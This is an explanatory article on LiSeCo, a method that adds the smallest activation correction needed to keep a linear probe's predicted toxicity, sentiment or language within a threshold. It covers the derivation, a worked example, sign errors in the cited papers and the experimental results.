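# Minimum-norm activation corrections that keep a linear probe's prediction in a safe half-space

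## Activations, linear probes and safe half-spaces

A minimum-norm activation correction is the smallest change to a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, that moves them out of a region a simple classifier labels unsafe. The method makes these corrections as the model generates each token (a word or piece of a word), without changing the trained weights. The classifier estimates a property of the text, such as its toxicity. Only if the estimate exceeds a limit set by the operator does the method add a correction vector, which it calculates with a short formula. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) built such a method, *LiSeCo* (Linear Semantic Control), for controlling toxicity and negative sentiment and for switching a model's output from English to Spanish. They tested it on three open models of roughly two to eight billion parameters. They present it as a form of optimal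 control that guarantees the activations end up in the permitted region.

### From one token to the next

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, turns each token of its input into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a running sum, which it calls the residual stream. The sum starts with the embedding, a vector that stands for the token itself. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so the vector after layer 12 is the embedding plus the outputs of the first twelve layers. Inside a layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron does further computation on the result.

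A token's activation at a given layer is the vector the model holds for that token after the layer. It has a few hundred entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Through attention, the last token's activation can carry information about all the text so far. After the final layer, the model multiplies the last token's activation by the unembedding matrix to get one number for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing each result by their sum. The model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

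An engineer can also add a vector to the running sum, just as the layers do. The vector stays in the sum, where every later layer reads it, unless one of them subtracts it. This could happen, since Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components remove what earlier layers added.

### Probes, scores and thresholds

To find out what an activation contains, Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding Intermediate Layers using Linear Classifier Probes*, proposed fitting linear classifiers to the activations at every layer. They called these classifiers probes and trained them entirely separately from the model. A linear probe consists of a weight vector w, with one weight for each entry of the activation, and a single number b, the intercept. For an activation x it computes the probe score

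s = w·x + b

which is just a weighted sum of the entries plus a constant. The logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), then turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. (Cheng and Amo Alonso leave b out of their formulas. It affects where the boundary described below sits, and not its shape.)

To train their toxicity probes, Cheng and Amo Alonso ran about 30,000 online comments, balanced between toxic and non-toxic, through each model and kept the activation of each comment's last token at every layer. An existing toxicity classifier gave each comment a label between 0 and 1. They then trained a separate probe for each layer on 80% of the comments, adjusting its weights to bring the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the labels. On the other 20%, probes in the middle layers were right about 90% of the time. Accuracy was a little over 80% for sentiment probes and close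 to 100% for probes that distinguish English from Spanish. Training took two minutes per layer on one graphics card, and for one of the models, using as few as 250 comments did not severely reduce accuracy. Because the labels come from another classifier, the toxicity probe learns to reproduce that classifier's labels, including any mistakes in them.

Now suppose the operator sets a threshold, the highest predicted probability allowed. The logistic function rises steadily with the score, so a limit on the probability is also a limit on the score, and solving for s gives the conversion:

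s = ln(p / (1 − p))

The right-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. A threshold of 0.5 means even odds and a score of 0. A threshold of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9 and a score of −2.20, and a threshold of 0.005 means odds of 1 to 199 and a score of −5.29. Cheng and Amo Alonso got their best results with the limit at 0.005. Near zero, small changes in the threshold change the score a lot. Going from 0.1 to 0.005 lowers the permitted score by about 3.1, which is more than the drop of 2.20 from 0.5 to 0.1. A predicted 0.005 corresponds to one case in two hundred only if the probe is well calibrated, which the conversion formula does not ensure.

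A threshold's boundary in activation space is flat. From any activation with a score of exactly −5.29, a move at right angles to w leaves the weighted sum, and therefore the score, unchanged. If activations have 4,000 entries, there are 3,999 independent directions of this kind, and together they span a hyperplane, the many-dimensional counterpart of a wall in a room. Every activation on one side of the hyperplane scores above the threshold. The hyperplane and everything on the other side make up the safe half-space. Here "safe" means only that the probe's score is at or below the threshold. A stricter threshold shifts the hyperplane along w without tilting or bending it. Two activations can be very far apart and still have the same score if the difference between them is parallel to the hyperplane.

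LiSeCo allows a lower limit on the probe's predicted probability as well as an upper one, which restricts activations to the region between two parallel hyperplanes. Setting the lower limit to zero removes one of these boundaries and leaves a half-space.

### Reading a property and changing it

All of this assumes that a concept like toxicity corresponds to a direction in activation space. The more general claim, that models represent high-level concepts as directions, is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They also doubt that the term means the same thing in all these papers.

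*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three meanings of linear representation. The oldest concerns word pairs. For example, the vector from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the one from "man" to "woman". The second is that a linear probe can measure a concept. The third is that adding a suitable vector changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts. A method that measures with a probe and then adds a vector depends on the second and third meanings, which are very easy to confuse.

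A probe that does well on fresh text is direct evidence that the activation holds linearly readable information about a property. The claim that the property can also be changed linearly depends on the rest of the model, because later layers must respond to the added vector by producing correspondingly different text. Lee and colleagues call the claims about reading and changing a property logically distinct, and stress that probing alone cannot establish that a model uses the information when it produces its output. Cheng and Amo Alonso found that, outside the English-to-Spanish task, even their most extreme settings did not remove the unwanted property altogether. They concluded that a linear change cannot always exactly control a property that a probe can decode linearly.

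Lee and colleagues want claims that a linear probe can read a property from activations to specify the model, layer, property and dataset, which is more detail than such claims usually give. Their example is a small model trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished white discs from black ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy. Redefining the property as "my" discs versus "yours" raised accuracy to 99% at the fourth layer of the same model.

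LiSeCo corrects activations from about the eighth layer onwards, and Cheng and Amo Alonso cite Park and colleagues for their assumption of linearity. Lee and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues' theorems cover only the representation right before the unembedding. For the earlier layers that LiSeCo corrects, there is decent experimental support, since most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network, but there is no settled explanation for this structure yet.

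Park and colleagues also describe how a probe can learn to use concepts other than the one it is trained to predict. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could learn to use signs of maleness as evidence of French. This would do little harm to its accuracy, at least on similar text, but a correction along its weights would partly target the wrong concept.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a probe's weights and a steering vector (a direction that one adds to activations) are different kinds of object, although a computer stores both as lists of the same length. If we rewrite a model so that one entry of every activation becomes ten times larger, and adjust the later layers to keep the output the same, the steering vector must be ten times larger in that entry to have the same effect, while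 the probe's weight for that entry must be ten times smaller to give the same score. Using a probe's weights as a direction of movement, as the minimum-norm correction does, therefore requires choosing how to measure distance between activations. The usual choice, ordinary straight-line length, is convenient, but Park and colleagues show that training does not single it out for the representations at the model's output.

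### Steering and control

Earlier methods added a fixed steering vector, usually at a fixed strength. Activation Addition, one of the baselines Cheng and Amo Alonso use, runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "hate" and "love", subtracts one activation from the other, and adds the difference when the model generates text. The difference-in-means method needs more data. It computes the vector as the average activation for one class of text minus the average for the other.

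A fixed push is the same wherever the activation starts. For example, say a steering vector lowers the probe score by 4, and the threshold is a predicted probability of 0.005, which corresponds to a score of −5.29. An activation at −7 is already safe, and the push moves it to −11 for no benefit. An activation at 3 moves to −1, where the predicted probability is still 0.27.

Cheng and Amo Alonso distinguish steering from control. In their terms, steering biases activations or outputs towards a desired result without guaranteeing it, while control enforces a stated range. By these definitions, adding a fixed vector is steering, and measuring each activation and moving it exactly as far as the threshold requires is control. They claim control only over activations. They call control of the model's behaviour an open problem and their method a step towards it.

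The word "control" also refers to a body of engineering theory. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) survey its links with language models in *When control meets large language models*, and argue that one can treat such a model as a dynamical system whose path an outside input can redirect. An optimal control problem has five parts. The state describes the system at a given moment; for a spacecraft it would be position and velocity, and here it is the activation. The dynamics are the rule that leads from one state to the next. Here that rule is the next layer, so the steps are in network depth rather than clock time. The input is what the controller adds, here a vector at each controlled layer. The cost is what the controller tries to keep low. For the spacecraft it would be fuel, and for LiSeCo it is the sum of the squared lengths of the added vectors, a proxy for damage to the quality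 of the text. The constraint is a condition that must hold regardless of the cost, here that the probe's predicted probability stays within the allowed range at every controlled layer. A solution is the set of inputs that meets the constraint at the lowest cost, given that each input also changes all later states. Cheng and Amo Alonso formulate the problem this way, then solve an easier version that treats each layer separately.

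The method guarantees that the corrected activation satisfies the layer's probe at every controlled layer. In the experiments, the corrected activations landed in the chosen range for all three models and all three tasks, as follows from the algebra. The algebra would work equally well for a probe trained on shuffled labels or one with random weights, because it needs only a weight vector and a threshold, whether or not the weights have anything to do with toxicity. The dispute is therefore over how useful a guarantee about a probe's prediction is to someone who cares about the text the model goes on to produce.

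## How the smallest correction is derived

LiSeCo starts from a single problem that covers every controlled layer. In the first version of the method, Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024), in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, set only an upper limit on each probe's predicted probability. The 2026 version of the paper adds a lower limit. With both limits, and with the intercepts that the paper leaves out, the problem for one token is to choose corrections θ₁, …, θ_T that minimise

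‖θ₁‖² + ‖θ₂‖² + … + ‖θ_T‖²

subject to these conditions:

- p_min ≤ σ(wₜ·(xₜ + θₜ) + bₜ) ≤ p_max at every controlled layer t
- xₜ₊₁ = layerₜ₊₁(xₜ + θₜ)
- x₀ = the embedding of the prompt

Here ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean length of θ, xₜ is the activation after layer t, and σ is the logistic function. The line with xₜ₊₁ describes the dynamics, which make the problem hard because a correction at layer 10 changes the input to layer 11 and therefore how much correction layer 11 needs.

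Control engineers usually solve problems of this type by dynamic programming. They work out the best last input for each state the system might be in, use those results to choose the input before it, and continue back to the start. Cheng and colleagues give two reasons for not doing this. First, a transformer's layers are highly non-convex functions, so a search can settle on corrections that no small change would improve even though much better ones exist, and there is no formula for the best solution. Second, working backwards would be slow because it would require backpropagation, the calculation of derivatives from the last layer to the first, every time the model generates a token.

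They therefore ignore the dynamics and find the shortest correction at each layer separately. They think finding the exact optimum matters little, because the squared lengths are only a proxy for similarity to the original model and the limits on the probes still apply.

The dynamics still operate when the model runs, so layer 11 receives the corrected output of layer 10, and the probe at layer 11 measures the resulting activation. The one-layer solutions, applied in order, therefore satisfy every condition of the original problem. The corrections may be larger in total than necessary, since a slightly larger correction at one layer could prevent the need for a much larger one later.

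### The shortest correction at one layer

For a layer with only an upper threshold, let s = w·x + b be the current probe score and c the target score, which is the threshold converted to log-odds. If s is at or below c, the activation x is already in the safe half-space and the smallest correction is zero. If s is above c, the score must fall by at least s − c. Adding θ to the activation changes the score by w·θ, since the intercept b cancels.

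The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality puts a limit on how much a vector of a given length can do. The dot product of two vectors is never larger in size than the product of their lengths, and it reaches that size only if the vectors are parallel. So any θ that lowers the score far enough satisfies

s − c ≤ |w·θ| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖θ‖

and its length must be at least (s − c) / ‖w‖. Only a vector parallel to w can be that short, and only one multiple of w has the right length and direction:

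θ = (c − s) w / ‖w‖²

Because w·w = ‖w‖², the dot product of the correction with w is c − s, so the score moves from s to c. Adding a component at right angles to w would make the correction longer without changing the score.

The papers reach the same formula through the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard set of equations and inequalities for minimising something under constraints. The method combines the cost and the constraint into one expression with a multiplier λ, which may not be negative:

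‖θ‖² + λ(w·(x + θ) + b − c)

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to θ is zero, so 2θ + λw = 0 and θ = −(λ/2)w. The conditions also require that either λ is zero or the corrected score is exactly c. If λ is zero, then θ is zero, which is allowed only when the activation was already safe. If λ is positive, substituting θ = −(λ/2)w into s + w·θ = c gives λ = 2(s − c) / ‖w‖², and substituting this λ into the expression for θ gives the formula above. The multiplier λ is the rate at which the squared length of the correction falls as the operator raises the permitted score c.

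Both versions of the LiSeCo paper start this proof by limiting the probability rather than the score, which leaves a small gap. The logistic curve is S-shaped, so the constraint function is not convex, and in general the KKT conditions are then only necessary. The best θ satisfies them, but other vectors might too. Writing the constraint in log-odds fixes this, because the constraint becomes linear and the squared length is convex, so any θ that meets the conditions is the unique minimum.

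The intercept needs care in practice. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) uses a closely related correction, which changes an activation as little as possible so that the scores of one set of probes match those of another. For brevity, it appends a constant 1 to the activation and treats the intercept as one more weight, then repeats the derivation with the intercept kept separate. The second version is safer to implement. Someone who puts the intercept into w and applies the formula directly will divide by ‖w‖² + b² instead of ‖w‖², and the correction will fall short of the threshold because part of it goes to the appended 1, which cannot change. Omitting the intercept leaves the corrected score off by exactly b. With b = 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the activation would end at a predicted probability of 0.73.

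The formula also shows what the correction keeps. For an activation that starts on the unsafe side, the corrected version is

x + θ = x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w + ((c − b) / ‖w‖²) w

The middle term removes the part of x that lies along w, and the last term adds back a fixed amount in that direction. All unsafe activations therefore end with the same score, however far past the threshold they started. The part of x at right angles to w stays the same.

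### A two-dimensional example

Suppose activations had only two entries, with w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (0.4, 0.2). The score is 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.2 = 2, so the predicted probability is 0.88. The squared length of w is 3² + 4² = 25. For a threshold of 0.5, the target score is 0, and the correction is (0 − 2) × (3, 4) / 25 = (−0.24, −0.32).

| Threshold | Target score | Correction | Length | Corrected activation |
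|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | (−0.24, −0.32) | 0.40 | (0.16, −0.12) |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | (−0.50, −0.67) | 0.84 | (−0.10, −0.47) |
| 0.005 | −5.29 | (−0.88, −1.17) | 1.46 | (−0.48, −0.97) |

Other vectors reach the boundary, but they are longer. Reaching a score of 0 takes a step of 0.40 along w, 0.50 if only the second entry changes, and 0.67 if only the first changes.

The length of the correction is the excess score divided by ‖w‖, so it depends on the probe's steepness as well as the activation's score. If training had produced weights of (30, 40), the boundary for a threshold of 0.5 would be in the same place, but the boundary for 0.005 would lie 0.11 beyond it instead of 1.06. The correction for the 0.005 threshold would then shrink from 1.46 to 0.51. Two probes that classify every activation the same way at a threshold of 0.5 can therefore require very different corrections at a stricter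 one.

### Ranges and the running algorithm

For a range, convert both limits to scores, c_min and c_max. An activation can violate only one of them at a time, so the correction is

- (c_max − s) w / ‖w‖² if s is above c_max,
- (c_min − s) w / ‖w‖² if s is below c_min,
- zero otherwise.

With a permitted range of 0.1 to 0.5, the activation in the example again moves down to a score of 0. An activation with a score of −4 would move up to −2.20, a correction of length 0.36 in the direction of w.

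Before generation starts, the engineer stores w, b, ‖w‖² and the target scores for each layer's probe. For each new token, the program then does the following:

1. It runs the model as far as the next controlled layer and takes the last token's activation x.
2. It computes the score s = w·x + b and compares it with the target scores.
3. If the score is outside the range, it adds the correction to x. Otherwise it leaves x alone.
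4. It passes the result to the next layer and repeats these steps at each controlled layer.
5. After the last layer, the model produces the next token as usual, and the process begins again.

Each score includes the effects of corrections at earlier layers, so if a correction at layer 10 persists into layer 11, the program may not need to make another one there. If layer 11 undoes the correction, the program corrects the activation again.

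With 4,096 entries and 32 layers, computing all the scores for a token takes only about 131,000 multiplications, while a model with eight billion parameters needs billions. The measured delay is larger than this suggests. In the 2024 version, Cheng and colleagues timed Llama-3-8B at 0.113 seconds per token without control and 0.132 seconds with it, an increase of about 17%. The increase was about 15% for Pythia-6.9B and 8% for Mistral-7B. They attribute the delay to checking at every layer whether a correction is necessary. Since the check involves so little arithmetic, most of the delay probably comes from the implementation.

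### Which way the weights point

So far w has pointed towards the property that the operator wants to limit, so that a higher score means more toxicity. The 2024 version has the opposite convention. Its probe has one column of weights for non-toxic text and another for toxic text, and w is the non-toxic column minus the toxic one. The predicted probability of toxicity is then at most p when w·x is at least ln(1/p − 1), and the correction is

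θ = (ln(1/p − 1) − w·x) w / ‖w‖²

Because ln(1/p − 1) is the negative of ln(p / (1 − p)), the weights, the score and the target all change sign, and the correction stays the same. In the example, w becomes (−3, −4), the score becomes −2 and the target for 0.005 becomes +5.29. The correction is again (−0.88, −1.17).

Combining parts of the two conventions can give the target the wrong sign. *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) adapts LiSeCo to make multilingual models write in a chosen language. Its formula pairs the target ln(1/α − 1), where α is the limit, with the condition that σ(w·x) exceeds the upper limit. If σ is the ordinary logistic function, that condition means that w points towards the class the limit applies to, so the target has the wrong sign. With a limit of 0.005, the correction would move the activation in the example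 to a score of +5.29, raising its predicted probability from 0.88 to 0.995. A test with a limit of 0.5 would not reveal the problem, because both versions of the target are then 0.

Michaelov and colleagues' description of the limits is also easy to misread. They label English 0 and Spanish 1, and say that a range of 0 to 0.1 restricts English. This is correct if the probe outputs the probability of English, but many programs output the probability of label 1, and the same range would then restrict Spanish. Their experimental code probably has the right signs, since they reused the original LiSeCo implementation and did get models to switch languages. A useful check for a new implementation is to correct one activation with a strict threshold and see whether its score moves the right way.

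The 2026 version of the LiSeCo paper has a different error, in the appendix. This version allows any strictly monotonic function ν (one that always rises or always falls) in place of the logistic function, so the target score should be ν⁻¹(p), the score at which ν equals p. The theorem in the appendix has ν(p) instead. With the logistic function and a threshold of 0.005, ν(p) is about 0.50, and the activation in the example would end at a predicted probability of 0.62. This is a misprint and the result stands, because the proof has the correct inverse one line before dropping it, and a later appendix also uses it. The proof also makes the upper limit's multiplier positive when the activation violates the lower limit. It should be the lower limit's multiplier, but the swap does not affect the formula.

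### A fixed budget instead of a fixed threshold

Cheng and colleagues also consider the reverse problem, though in 2024 they left testing it to future work. Here the operator limits the length of the correction to √β and asks for the lowest predicted probability of toxicity within that budget. Cauchy-Schwarz again gives the answer. A vector of length √β can lower the score by at most √β ‖w‖, and it does so by pointing directly against w:

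θ = −√β w / ‖w‖

The 2026 version has a plus sign here. Its proof first reduces the task, correctly, to making w·(x + θ) as small as possible, and then maximises w·θ. For the example with a budget of 0.40, the minus sign takes the score from 2 to 0, while the plus sign takes it to 4 and the predicted probability to 0.98. The solution in the 2024 version also has a plus sign, but there it is right, because w points towards non-toxic text. (The 2024 statement of the problem has its own sign error: it minimises the negative logarithm of the toxic probability, which would make toxicity more likely.)

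This variant adds the same vector to every activation, so it is a steering vector with a probe's weights as its direction, and it shares the weaknesses of adding any fixed vector. Only activations within a distance of √β of the safe half-space are guaranteed to reach it.

### The same formula as an attack

The formula for the correction is older than its use in language models. In *DeepFool* (2015), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for the smallest adversarial perturbation, meaning the smallest change to an input that changes a classifier's answer. For a linear classifier with two classes, this perturbation moves the input straight to the boundary. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives it as −f(x) w / ‖w‖², where f(x) = w·x + b. This is the minimum-norm correction with a target score of 0, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5.

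For classifiers with curved boundaries, DeepFool approximates the classifier with a linear one at the current point, takes a step, and repeats. A linear probe needs only one step because the approximation is exact.

An attacker wants to change the classifier's answer without changing the content of the image, while someone controlling a language model wants the toxicity of the text to change along with the probe's answer. The algebra is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether the content changed or only the answer did. Making the correction as short as possible does not help distinguish these outcomes, since attackers also want the shortest change. Which correction is shortest also depends on how length is measured, and *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) replaces Euclidean length with a measure based on how activations vary.

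### What the proof covers

For any activation that reaches a controlled layer, the method applies the shortest correction that satisfies that layer's probe constraint. Cheng and colleagues (2024) say that the method keeps activations out of the disallowed region "in probability", but the proof involves no random events. The only probability in it is the number the probe computes, and the result always holds for that number.

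It holds regardless of what the layers do, which is unusual for a control problem. A spacecraft's engines change its velocity directly, but its position changes only as it travels, so it may be impossible for the craft to reach a given place within one second. LiSeCo adds its input directly to the activation that the probe measures, and it can change every entry. Even if someone replaced layer 11 with a random function, the program could measure the output and move it into the permitted range. Changing one entry with a non-zero weight would be enough, as in the example, where changing only the first entry also reached the boundary but required a larger correction.

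The proof requires w to be non-zero. If every weight were zero, all activations would have the same score, b, and no correction could change it. Very small weights can make the correction very long, because its length is the excess score divided by ‖w‖. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026), which derives the same formula for models that process images and text, adds 0.000001 to ‖w‖² to avoid dividing by zero. Every correction then falls short of the target. The shortfall is negligible for a weight vector of length 5, but for one of length 0.001 the correction would close only half the gap.

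The guarantee also requires that the correction have no maximum length. An engineer might well want a limit, to keep the program from producing activations unlike any the later layers have processed, but the guarantee would then cover only activations that start close enough to the permitted region, as in the fixed-budget variant.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Many models store activations in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which neighbouring numbers between 4 and 8 are about 0.03 apart. A target score of −5.293 would be rounded to −5.281, which gives a predicted probability of 0.00506 and exceeds the limit of 0.005 before any correction is applied. More extreme limits need more precision. Michaelov and colleagues got their best results for most of their eight models with a limit of 10⁻⁸. When the probability must stay above a limit instead of below it, the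 equivalent limit is 1 − 10⁻⁸, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1, making the target score infinite. Computing the target scores once in 64-bit arithmetic avoids this.

The formula puts the activation exactly on the boundary, where a small remaining rounding error can leave it on the wrong side. To guard against this, the program can replace c with c − m, where m is a small positive safety margin, both when deciding whether to correct an activation and when computing the correction. In the example, a margin of 0.1 lowers the target probability from 0.005 to about 0.0045 and lengthens the correction by 0.1/5 = 0.02.

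DeepFool has the same difficulty, since it can stop exactly on the boundary. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), DeepFool lengthens the whole perturbation by a small constant factor to push the input across the boundary. This works less well for corrections, because the margin is then proportional to the size of the correction. Making every correction 2% longer would move an activation with a score of 2 about 0.15 past a target of −5.29, but an activation that started only 0.01 above the target would end up 0.0002 past it, which is far too little to absorb rounding in a 16-bit format.

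## The case for a hard constraint at every layer

LiSeCo treats the probe's threshold as a hard constraint. The usual alternative is a penalty, which adds the size of the violation to the objective and looks for the best compromise. Cheng and colleagues classify earlier methods as penalty-based, including Plug and Play Language Models (2019), which turns the desired property into an objective and optimises it during generation.

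The two-dimensional example with weights (3, 4) shows the difference. The activation's score was 2 and a threshold of 0.005 required a score of −5.29, so the excess was 7.29. A simple penalty method would choose the θ that minimises

‖θ‖² + μ(7.29 + w·θ)²

where μ is the weight on the violation. The solution points in the same direction as LiSeCo's correction but leaves a fraction 1 / (1 + μ‖w‖²) of the excess in place. With μ = 0.1, the score is still 2.08 too high. It ends at −3.21, a predicted probability of 0.039, which is nearly eight times the limit. A larger μ shrinks this remainder but never removes it. Since the remainder is a fixed fraction of the excess, the activations that start deepest in the unsafe half also end up furthest from the safe one. A hard constraint puts them all on the boundary.

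### What the operator gains

With LiSeCo, the operator sets a threshold on the probe's prediction instead of a steering strength. The strength of a steering vector has no natural unit, and activations differ in size between layers and models, so a strength that does nothing in one model can ruin the text in another. The threshold can be the same number at every layer because the formula computes the size of the correction.

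Cheng and Amo Alonso contrast LiSeCo, which leaves safe activations unchanged, with Linear AcT, a 2024 method based on optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. Linear AcT multiplies each entry of the activation by one number and adds another, with both numbers chosen so that, for example, the entries for toxic texts come to resemble those for non-toxic ones. If both kinds of text have the same spread of values, the method simply adds the difference in means. Linear AcT applies the same transformation whether or not an activation already looks non-toxic, and it pushes towards only one of the two classes. LiSeCo can push activations into a range from either side, and it changes them only along w.

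The idea of a smallest sufficient correction also covers at least one method with a different origin. LoReFT (2024) learns a few directions, the rows of a matrix R, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. It also learns a rule for what an activation's components along these directions should be. Cheng and Amo Alonso prove that its correction,

θ = Rᵀ(desired components − Rx),

is the shortest vector that produces those components. If R has the single row w/‖w‖, the desired component is always c/‖w‖ and the probe has no intercept, this becomes LiSeCo's correction for an unsafe activation. Cheng and Amo Alonso consider LoReFT suitable for editing activations in the prompt, but less so for control token by token, which is what LiSeCo does.

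Finally, LiSeCo needs no gradients while the model generates text, unlike Plug and Play, which computes them to find each change. It treats each layer as a black box, so an engineer can wrap the same code around the layers of different models and change the threshold without retraining.

All these advantages concern activations and computing costs. Whether they lead to better text is a question for experiments.

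### Models, prompts and baselines

Cheng and Amo Alonso tested LiSeCo on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. They had the models continue prompts without toxicity, without negative sentiment, or in Spanish after an English opening. The sentiment probes, the least accurate of the three kinds, were trained on film reviews, tweets, and Yelp and Amazon reviews. The language probes were trained on FLORES, which has the same sentences in many languages. LiSeCo corrected activations from layer 8 onwards, because correcting the earliest layers too made two of the three models' text much less natural.

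The toxicity test in the 2024 version was small. Cheng and colleagues took 300 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings from the web. Half had a toxic continuation in the original source. Each model wrote up to 50 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. The main comparison used only the prompts that the uncontrolled model continued in a toxic way. Llama had 25 of these, so one text moves its result by four percentage points. Mistral and Pythia-6.9B, which Gemma later replaced, had 37 each. For the English-to-Spanish task in the 2026 version, if the margins next to the averages are standard errors, they imply a test set of about 100 prompts.

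The baselines in the 2026 version are Activation Addition, Linear AcT and prompting an instruction-tuned model, which its developer has trained further to follow instructions. The prompt for toxicity and sentiment was to continue the text with care and respect and avoid harmful or negative content, and the prompt for the language task was to continue it in Spanish. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues called instruction tuning the gold standard because it relies on extensive further training of the whole model.

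Activation Addition was a weak baseline. Its steering vector for toxicity came from just two words, "toxicity" and "kindness", and the one for language came from "hello" and "hola". It added the vector at one layer and only at the first token position, while LiSeCo could correct most of the layers at every new token. Cheng and Amo Alonso tried three layers and six strengths. They found that every strength from 1 upwards made the models repeat tokens, but they report layer 15 with a strength of 1 as the best setting. Either the description is wrong or the best version of this baseline produced broken text. The paper also lists "optimism" as the source and "despair" as the target for the sentiment vector. If the code uses the same order, the vector points the wrong way and would make the text gloomier. Beating this baseline is therefore poor evidence that LiSeCo beats steering vectors in general.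 Linear AcT, which learns from many examples, is a stronger baseline.

### Probe scores and generated text

The constraint at each layer forces the probe scores into the chosen range. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues summarised each text's scores as a weighted average of the predicted probabilities at all the layers. If every layer's probability is at or below the limit, so is any weighted average of them. A plot of these averages is therefore a good test of whether the code works, but it provides no evidence that the model writes less toxic text.

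The corrections did not guarantee how the text itself would change. The clearest success was the switch to Spanish. With corrections from layer 8 onwards, a separate language classifier gave the continuations an average probability of being Spanish of 0.987 for Llama, 0.988 for Mistral and 0.919 for Gemma. Stricter limits reduced toxicity and unwanted sentiment but did not eliminate them. In the 2024 experiments, LiSeCo with a limit of 0.01 reduced Llama's toxicity about as much as instruction tuning did.

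One of the Spanish examples shows that the text can lag well behind the activations. Given the prompt "This flight is not the only option if you want", Llama continued in Spanish at once. Gemma finished the sentence in English with a flight from San Francisco to Honolulu, started the next one with "You can also take a", and only then changed to Spanish. The program had been moving Gemma's activations into the range the probes classify as Spanish since the first of these English tokens, at every layer from the eighth to the last.

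A further limitation of the toxicity and sentiment results is that, in the 2026 version, the same external classifier labels the probe's training data and judges the generated text. If the classifier flags swear words but misses polite contempt, the probe will learn to do the same, the correction will steer the model away from swearing, and the classifier will count contemptuous text as a success. The experiment therefore tests whether LiSeCo can lower the score of the classifier that the probe imitates. This is a reasonable way to test the correction on its own, because a disagreement between two definitions of toxicity can't obscure the result, but it doesn't show how people would rate the text.

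In their 2024 experiments, Cheng and colleagues trained the probes on comments labelled by people but judged the output with a classifier trained on tweets. The rank correlation between the probes' scores for the texts and the classifier's was 0.38 for Mistral, 0.20 for Llama and a statistically insignificant 0.06 for Pythia. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the texts in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. These correlations are low, given that the probes were 86 to 90% accurate on data like their training comments. The language task suffers less from this problem because people rarely disagree about whether a sentence is in Spanish.

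Another difficulty is that if a researcher selects prompts because the uncontrolled model happened to continue them in a toxic way, almost any disturbance could reduce toxicity by producing a different continuation. Every method in the 2024 experiments did reduce it, including Activation Addition with its strings of repeated tokens. The baselines do not include a random push of the same length as LiSeCo's correction, which would show how much of the effect is due to the direction.

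The results for harmless text partly answer this worry. Cheng and Amo Alonso also tested prompts that the uncontrolled models had continued safely. A mere disturbance should make some of these texts worse, but LiSeCo kept their safety and naturalness close to the original. Prompting and Activation Addition made them less natural, as did Linear AcT to a lesser extent. This is the best support for the claim that LiSeCo leaves safe text alone. The algebra doesn't guarantee it, because the formula skips only activations whose scores are within the limit, and a harmless sentence can exceed a limit of 0.005. For example, LiSeCo will correct a harmless sentence if the probe gives it a probability of 0.02.

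### Measuring whether text is natural

The 2026 version measures naturalness by the text's perplexity under another language model, Qwen-2.5-3B. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the scoring model gave each token. A perplexity of 10 means that the scoring model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Llama's Spanish continuations had an average perplexity of 11.0, Mistral's 11.8 and Gemma's 10.6.

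Low perplexity usually suggests fluent text, but a phrase repeated over and over is also easy to predict. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues rated the naturalness of texts on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced each one. In a sample of 500 continuations, their ratings did not correlate with perplexity, because Activation Addition's repetitive output had low perplexity. They therefore relied mainly on the human ratings. The 2026 version relies on perplexity despite this result.

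This flaw probably favours Activation Addition in a comparison with LiSeCo, but it could favour LiSeCo if LiSeCo's own text becomes repetitive. In one of the 2024 examples, which starts with "Every Monday we publish the most unbelievable stories", Mistral's continuation turns into long rows of quotation marks at limits of 0.01 and 0.1. The 2026 version repeats the example with a limit of 0.01, and Mistral writes fluently about rock climbing.

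On the same prompt, LiSeCo also changed the subject of the text, which neither perplexity nor a toxicity score measures. Without control, Gemma continued with a news story about a teacher charged with sexual assault. With LiSeCo and a limit of 0.01, it wrote about a man in Russia who had stolen a cow and tried to sell it as his pet dog. The second story is less disturbing and just as readable. The change of subject hardly matters for an open-ended prompt, but it matters a great deal if a user has asked for a summary of the news.

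### The comparison with difference in means

Michaelov and colleagues tested meaning as well as language in September 2026. The group includes Amo Alonso, one of LiSeCo's inventors, so this follow-up is not an independent replication. But their main baseline, difference in means, is much stronger than Activation Addition, and they calculated its vectors from the same 997 FLORES sentences per language that they used for the probes.

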